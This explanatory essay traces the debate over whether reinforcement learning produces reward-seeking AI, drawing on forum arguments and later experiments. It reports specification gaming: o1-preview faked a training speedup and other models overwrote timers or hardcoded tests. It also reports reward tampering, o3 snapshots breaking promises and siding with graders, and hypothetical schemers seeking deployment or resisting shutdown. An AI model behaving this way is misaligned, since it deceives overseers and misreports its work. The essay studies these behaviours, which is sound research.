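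Besides his partial retraction over "Reward is enough", Turner accepted that *Risks from Learned Optimization* reflected good implicit models of how reward shapes a policy. Van Merwijk objected to "implicit" and said that the understanding had been very explicit. Turner also told Hubinger that he would most expect Hubinger and Shah to have understood the post already, and he had written in a footnote to the post that he had met several alignment researchers who had absorbed the lesson. But he still thought that few people had absorbed it deeply, and that a few who told him the point was obvious had not.

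Turner relied mostly on private experience for this. He told Hubinger that a senior researcher, when asked what would result from a specific training scenario, had explicitly made this kind of mistake and acknowledged it. Another respected researcher had apparently made the same mistake some time after discussing the post with him. Turner said that he was explaining the post's points every week, and that this made it irrelevant who had said what in earlier writings. That holds only for someone who took part in those conversations, since outsiders can't check which researchers he meant, what they said, or how many others had answered correctly.

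The testimony that the point was already known is also biased, because people who comment to say so are likely to be people who know it, and several of them had published versions of it. Hubinger's estimate depends on who counts as a "serious" researcher, and it would be easy to leave out anyone who gets this wrong. Neither side cited a survey, and Ngo's prediction that reinforcement learning researchers would answer careful questions sensibly remained untested.

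### Knowing the point and using it

Shah's account explains how both sides could be describing the same people. He agreed with Turner that he often had to explain that reward may not be the optimization target, but he did not think his listeners completely failed to understand this. He wrote that the point "mostly hasn't propagated into some parts of their other reasoning about alignment". He partly disagreed with Cotra's report for similar reasons.

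Such people would pass Ngo's test of understanding, which was whether they answered correctly when asked, but they would fail Turner's. Turner guessed that most alignment theorists might answer correctly when pressed, and think correctly about their own training runs, but still argued from what training selects for in their everyday theorizing. He later complained that when he pointed out a mistake to such people, they could cite another of their beliefs and say that they did not hold the mistaken view in general.

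As an example of the misunderstanding, Turner quoted a blog post that Shah and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov had written some years earlier. It said that systems trained by reinforcement learning optimize only the features specified in the reward function and are indifferent to anything left out. Taken literally, this is false. The CoinRun agent was rewarded for reaching the coin but learned to run right. Shah agreed that the sentence was not literally true but defended it as reasonable shorthand. He thought he had probably understood the point when he wrote it, and was confident that he had by late 2021, when he was working on goal misgeneralization. In such cases, which include CoinRun, a policy learns a different goal from the intended one. Almost every example in that project had required predicting a specific way in which reward would fail to be the target.

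Turner apologized for seeming to suggest that Shah had not understood, and said he was more convinced that Shah had understood early than he was about nearly anyone else on the site. He still thought the sentence would reliably give readers false beliefs. Shah disagreed about machine learning researchers, the blog post's audience. But he took the possibility more seriously than he had a year before, largely because Turner had been pressing some of them on the point and they had not grasped it as quickly as Shah expected. Shah's account is second-hand and concerns an unknown number of people, but he had been inclined to disagree with Turner, and it counts against Ngo's optimism about the wider field.

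The exchange shows a weakness in Turner's standard, since a writer can use loose language and still correctly predict what training will produce. Ngo's standard is too easy to meet, because a person can give the right answer and then forget it when forecasting what an AI will do. Predictions about particular training setups are better evidence of what researchers believe than either standard. Shah did well on that measure, and the unnamed senior researcher did badly. Ngo asked for this kind of evidence when he raised Cotra's threat model, but Turner did not provide it in his reply.

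Correctly predicting reward-seeking would not count as a mistake by any of these standards. Paul Christiano, another critic in the thread, expected training to favour policies that choose actions for their reward, because such policies would perform better. This argument supports the empirical claim and does not depend on definitions.

Van Merwijk offered a simpler explanation for Turner's frustration. One person understands something and explains it. A second person doesn't understand the explanation, works the idea out alone, writes a new version and concludes that the first person lacked the insight. A third person then does the same with the second person's explanation. Van Merwijk suspected that Turner was the second person, and pointed out that by Turner's own account, people kept making the mistake after he had explained it. Järviniemi's experience fits the first half of this story,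 because *Risks from Learned Optimization* contained the idea but Järviniemi, a careful reader, needed Turner's post to see it.

Turner had evidently heard the "already known" reply many times by 2025. Posting as TurnTrout, he criticized a paper that compared AI systems gaming their tests to the people of Hanoi who farmed rats in 1902 to collect a bounty on rat tails. He objected that those people wanted money before the bounty existed, whereas an AI does not start out wanting reward. He hoped the mistake was obvious to readers of the forum, "who I am told already internalized this lesson long ago".

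### Yoshua Bengio's talk

The most prominent living expert Turner cited as holding the view is Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and Turing Award winner. In a retrospective comment on his post, Turner reproduced a slide from a talk Bengio had recently given at an alignment workshop as an instance of the mistake. The talk was probably *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment* (2023), which is mainly about how one might get numerical guarantees that an AI is safe. Turner says he challenged Bengio during questions and Bengio was incredulous that he disagreed. They talked afterwards and Turner sent him the essay, but Bengio disagreed with that too. Turner found this especially worrying because Bengio influences AI policy.

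A commenter suggested that the two had misunderstood each other. Bengio might have meant that training searches for a policy that maximizes reward, while Turner was denying that the resulting policy maximizes reward. Turner was fairly sure this was wrong. He recalled Bengio saying, strongly and confidently, that trained policies would by default maximize reward even in situations unlike those in training, and citing the paper by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne on the next slide. But Turner added that Bengio later seemed to clarify or back down from these claims, in a way that did not fit the slides. Turner said he was left confused about Bengio's overall position.

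If Turner remembered the talk correctly, Bengio was making the empirical claim, so at least one very eminent researcher expected reward optimizers by default in 2023. It is less clear whether he also held the definitional claim. In *2025-era "reward hacking"*, Turner attributes to Bengio the view that reinforcement learning is unsafe because it leads to reward maximizers by definition. That goes further than Turner's earlier account, in which Bengio cited a paper that reaches its conclusion from stated assumptions.

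Bengio's later writing does not depend on the definitional claim. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which Bengio wrote with Cohen and others, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world instead of acting in it. One of its reasons for avoiding AI agents is the danger that they will pursue goals their operators never specified, such as self-preservation, which an agent could do without caring about reward.

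## Whether trained models seek reward

Paul Christiano's objection in 2022 shifted the argument from who believed that trained systems would seek reward to whether they will. If a model trained in 2026 seeks reward, that supports those who predicted it, but it can't show how many people believed it in July 2022, or why.

### The case that training favours reward-seekers

Christiano accepted that trained policies are probably not purely optimizing anything, and that training does not find the best possible policy. But he thought that once a system has a sophisticated understanding of the world, a policy that follows the rule "select actions that I expect would lead to reward" will tend to outperform one that tries to complete the task. For example, if the people who rate a chatbot's answers slightly prefer confident ones, a policy that works out what they like will outscore one that only tries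 to be accurate. He argued that a policy's higher score is already a strong reason to expect training to find it.

Turner replied that a policy learns only from the experiences it has, and a capable policy can influence which ones it has. His example is an agent that has learned to collect raspberries, each worth a reward of 1. A maze contains a blueberry worth 100. If the agent foresees that getting the blueberry would turn it into a blueberry-seeker, it will stay out of the maze, because a blueberry-seeker would collect fewer raspberries. It never gets the reward of 100, so training never strengthens the behaviour that would have earned it.

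One commenter objected that an agent that can foresee the effects of its own training can also foresee the reward, so any sensible planning agent would go for the blueberry. The commenter was willing to bet that EfficientZero, a program that plans with a learned model of its environment, would do so. Another commenter answered that such an agent still chooses by values it has learned, which may not match the reward. Turner compared the blueberry to a vice, saying that people noticed vices are habit-forming long before they knew the brain has a reward system. The objection holds for an agent that ranks its plans by predicted reward, but an agent that ranks them by raspberries can predict the reward of 100 and still have no reason to pursue it.

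Christiano made a stronger point about how often reward and task diverge. He doubted that incomplete exploration would lead an agent to value the task instead of the reward unless the two matched perfectly in practice, which he called "an extremely strong condition". Steven Byrnes answered that a close match early in training might be enough. An agent that has come to like completing tasks and understands its situation may avoid cases where task and reward diverge, just as Byrnes avoids addictive drugs. As another commenter noted, this is plausible if they diverge only in rare cases, such as when the AI could seize control of the reward. It is less plausible for the chatbot, which encounters the raters' bias in every conversation.

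Some models think about how training will change them. In October 2026, Apollo Research, a safety lab, published the report *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*.

Turner has since dropped one of his arguments. He had reasoned that reward could become a system's main goal only if the system thought about reward early in training, when it would not yet know what reward was. In December 2025 he wrote that this fails for language models, which are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. They may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen.

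Turner gave two more reasons for thinking reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. Models may have learned the stereotype that smart AIs want reward, and act it out. It also seems easy to make a model prioritize reward, perhaps just by telling it to. He still predicts that reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer.

Later work has tried to specify when Christiano's argument holds. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a 2025 essay by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, starts from the principle that training strengthens whatever in a model leads to rewarded behaviour. It finds that models with very different motives could score equally well:

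- A reward-seeker wants the reward itself.
- A schemer wants something else in the long run, such as paperclips, and earns reward so that it will have influence once developers deploy it.
- A model with a patchwork of narrow motives might want to pass tests in one setting and please raters in another.

Since the score can't distinguish these models, the outcome also depends on which motives training produces most readily. A patchwork does worse on an unfamiliar task, where the model may know what would earn reward but have no motive that fits. Varied training therefore favours reward-seekers and schemers, but a patchwork may be enough if developers use only a handful of reward functions. Mallen and Shlegeris also think many current models finish training without adopting cheats that would have raised their reward, because they never tried them, which lends some support to Turner's point about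 exploration. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds the caveat that the selection model leaves out how an AI's motives might change when it reflects on them.

*Physics of RL* presents a toy mathematical model of the point about variety. On each attempt at a task, the simulated system either reasons about reward or uses a task-specific skill, and training strengthens whichever approach gets more reward. With a single task, reasoning about reward comes to dominate if it starts out more effective or if the system gets better at it quickly enough. With many tasks, reasoning about reward has a further advantage if improvements in it carry over to other tasks better than improvements in task-specific skills do.

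In the simulations, a system that rarely reasons about reward at first can still end up doing so most of the time if it trains on enough different tasks. Each tenfold drop in the initial tendency multiplies the number of tasks needed by roughly the same factor.

This result depends on assumptions that nobody has yet checked in real training runs. For example, the toy model assumes that learning to do a task directly does not improve the system's performance when it reasons about reward. One commenter also wanted the model to account for the difficulty of learning to reason about reward. If that reasoning works only when the system already has the task-specific skill, it may not be worth learning.

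### Whether ignoring reward makes a system safe

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued that Turner's conclusion would not be reassuring even if it were true. In a reply to his 2024 essay, Kosoy agreed that deep learning often settles on a policy that does not earn the most reward, but noted that engineers design reinforcement learning algorithms to maximize reward. Kosoy argued that if an AI would be unsafe when the algorithm works as designed, a failure to learn the reward is unlikely to make it safe. Kosoy compared relying on such a failure to hoping that errors in the equations will get a rocket to the Moon.

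Byrnes partly agreed, but described a case where two errors might cancel out. Suppose an AI could get the maximum reward by hacking into its own memory, through a series of actions it would almost never hit on by chance. If it understood where those actions led, it might avoid them because it did not want its goals to change, and so never learn to want the hack. The first error would be that the reward function rewards hacking, and the second would be that the AI failed to learn that part of it.

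Kosoy replied that this just replaces wireheading with another failure that could be as bad or worse, because nothing in the example steers the AI towards what people want. Byrnes had claimed only that such a cancellation might be one part of a plan. His example prevents wireheading, but Kosoy is right that the AI could still cause disaster in other ways.

A comment under *Physics of RL* gives an example in which the difference might matter little to the user. Someone wants to be healthier and trains a powerful AI with a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. An AI that seeks the reward itself might wipe out humanity and set its own reward signal to infinity. An AI that seeks good readings might force the user to exercise forever and stop anyone from switching it off. Turner's thesis that systems won't primarily seek reward would rule out the first outcome but not the second.

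### Reward optimization and specification gaming

Language models already cheat in much milder ways. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* describes a test in which the evaluation group METR asked OpenAI's o1-preview to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model without changing what the script did. After failing to speed it up, o1-preview made the script copy an existing model and add random noise to simulate the training. One critic of Turner wrote that models cheat like this because reward is what they optimize. Turner drafted a post admitting that some of his predictions had been wrong, but then decided that his 2022 essay had been about something else.

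In December 2025, Turner argued that people use "reward hacking" for two behaviours. Reward optimization means trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function so it always returns the largest possible number. Specification gaming means finding an unintended way to produce a high-scoring result, such as hardcoding the answers to tests instead of writing the program. He said that almost everything people had observed was specification gaming, which his 2022 argument did not rule out.

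Specification gaming can be hard to distinguish from reward tampering. One commenter mentioned a model that was supposed to minimize a function's running time and overwrote the timer to show zero seconds. This resembles reward tampering, but another commenter preferred to treat the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, which would make the overwrite specification gaming.

A model's written reasoning does not settle whether it seeks reward either. If a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", Turner sees four possible explanations. The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating the way people write about AIs. It may want reward as a means to something else. Or it may value reward for its own sake, which is the only explanation of the four that would contradict his forecast.

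A model that cheats may not even have been rewarded for cheating in training. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, by ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, describes an experiment in which a model became more likely to cheat after training on answers that did not cheat. The researchers used a form of context distillation, which has a model answer with certain instructions and then trains it to give the same answers without them. The cleaned training set had only 146 examples. The reasoning that accompanied the answers mentioned a test case in half of the examples, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32%, and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. The model may have learned to focus on passing tests from this reasoning, even though the reasoning led to honest answers.

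For evidence on reward optimization itself, Turner cited Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), in which researchers tried to nudge a Claude model, step by step, towards modifying its own reward function. The model did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials by Turner's count, which he took as support for his forecast. The experiment is now old and concerned only tampering. Turner acknowledged that there was no experimental data on models that choose ordinary actions because those actions maximize reward.

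He also made two public predictions that others could check. The first says that nobody will publish a credible result showing a system that meets all of these conditions:

- When it has a clear choice, it takes reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward, more than 70% of the time and across varied tasks.
- The behaviour comes from standard reinforcement learning, not from instructions or demonstrations that teach it to maximize reward.
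- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

The second prediction is about a stricter result, which must also show that the model isn't just imitating descriptions of AI in its training data. One way to show this would be to replicate the behaviour in a model trained on no text about AI.

The condition about influencing the signal makes Turner's first prediction harder to falsify than it would be if it used his own definition of a reward optimizer. A model that reliably chose reward over the task, without tampering or deceiving anyone, would fit the definition but would not falsify the prediction.

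### Tests of what models think their graders want

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for a broader kind of reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They asked how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A grader is the automated process that scores the model's output.

As with the two trash robots, good behaviour alone can't reveal the motive, so the researchers had to make the model believe that its grader's preferences differed from those of its users or developers. The model might disbelieve a statement in the prompt or recognize it as a test, so they instead trained it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that treated the false belief as fact. The documents described what graders and users preferred, but not how AI models responded, so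 the model could not copy the behaviour from them.

In one version, the documents implied that the grader preferred list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while users preferred ordinary loops. A second copy of the model learned the reverse. The researchers then compared how often each copy used comprehensions:

grader gap = rate when the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops − rate when the grader wants loops and users want comprehensions

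The gap is positive when the model sides with the grader and negative when it sides with the users. Teaching only one belief would not be enough, because a model that learned what the grader liked might infer that users liked it too.

The researchers checked the method on models whose leanings they already knew. They trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right target, but on three of four sets of tasks it showed the version trained to please users leaning slightly towards the grader. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained with rewards that led them to cheat on coding tests. On short programming tasks, the average grader gap for comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but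 only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents did not mention the cheats these models had learned, so the results suggest that the models had learned a more general tendency to please the grader.

The main experiment used four snapshots of OpenAI's o3, taken at different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided with the grader more strongly on average, though the trend was clear on some sets and mixed on others. When the conflict was between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, how strongly the snapshots favored one side over another changed much less. This suggests that o3 was becoming more responsive to graders in particular, not to authority in general.

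The researchers then tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool it needed to finish the job. The documents implied either that the grader wanted the task completed at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader wanted completion | Broke its promise when the grader wanted honesty |
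|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so believing that the grader wanted completion did not make it less honest. It became much more honest when it believed that the grader wanted honesty. A second task, in which the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

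This is the best evidence so far for a version of Christiano's forecast, because the tendency grew during ordinary training and the researchers measured it by changing what the model believed. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This suggests that representing the grader had helped the model score well.

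The o3 evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks. The researchers also had to adjust their documents and training method extensively to get reliable results, and the extra training may have changed the models in unintended ways.

The results do not meet the conditions of either of Turner's predictions. A model that breaks a promise in order to finish a job is still doing the job, and it is not tampering with its reward. One example comes closer to seeking reward instead of doing the task. A user asked a snapshot of the model from late in training for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. The researchers say they picked this example by hand, so it shows that such behaviour occurs but not how often.

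The method also can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that values it as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Similarly, a commenter on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* thought the correct interpretation of the late o3 snapshot's reasoning was "we can't tell what it is", though many people's first reaction was that the model was just a reward-seeker.

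Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes a more direct test. Developers would honestly offer an AI full control of its own training in an isolated container and see whether it set its reward to the maximum. A model that cared only about its current reward should accept if it believed the offer, but might refuse if it suspected a trick. A model that mainly wanted developers to deploy it would have reason to refuse even if it trusted them.
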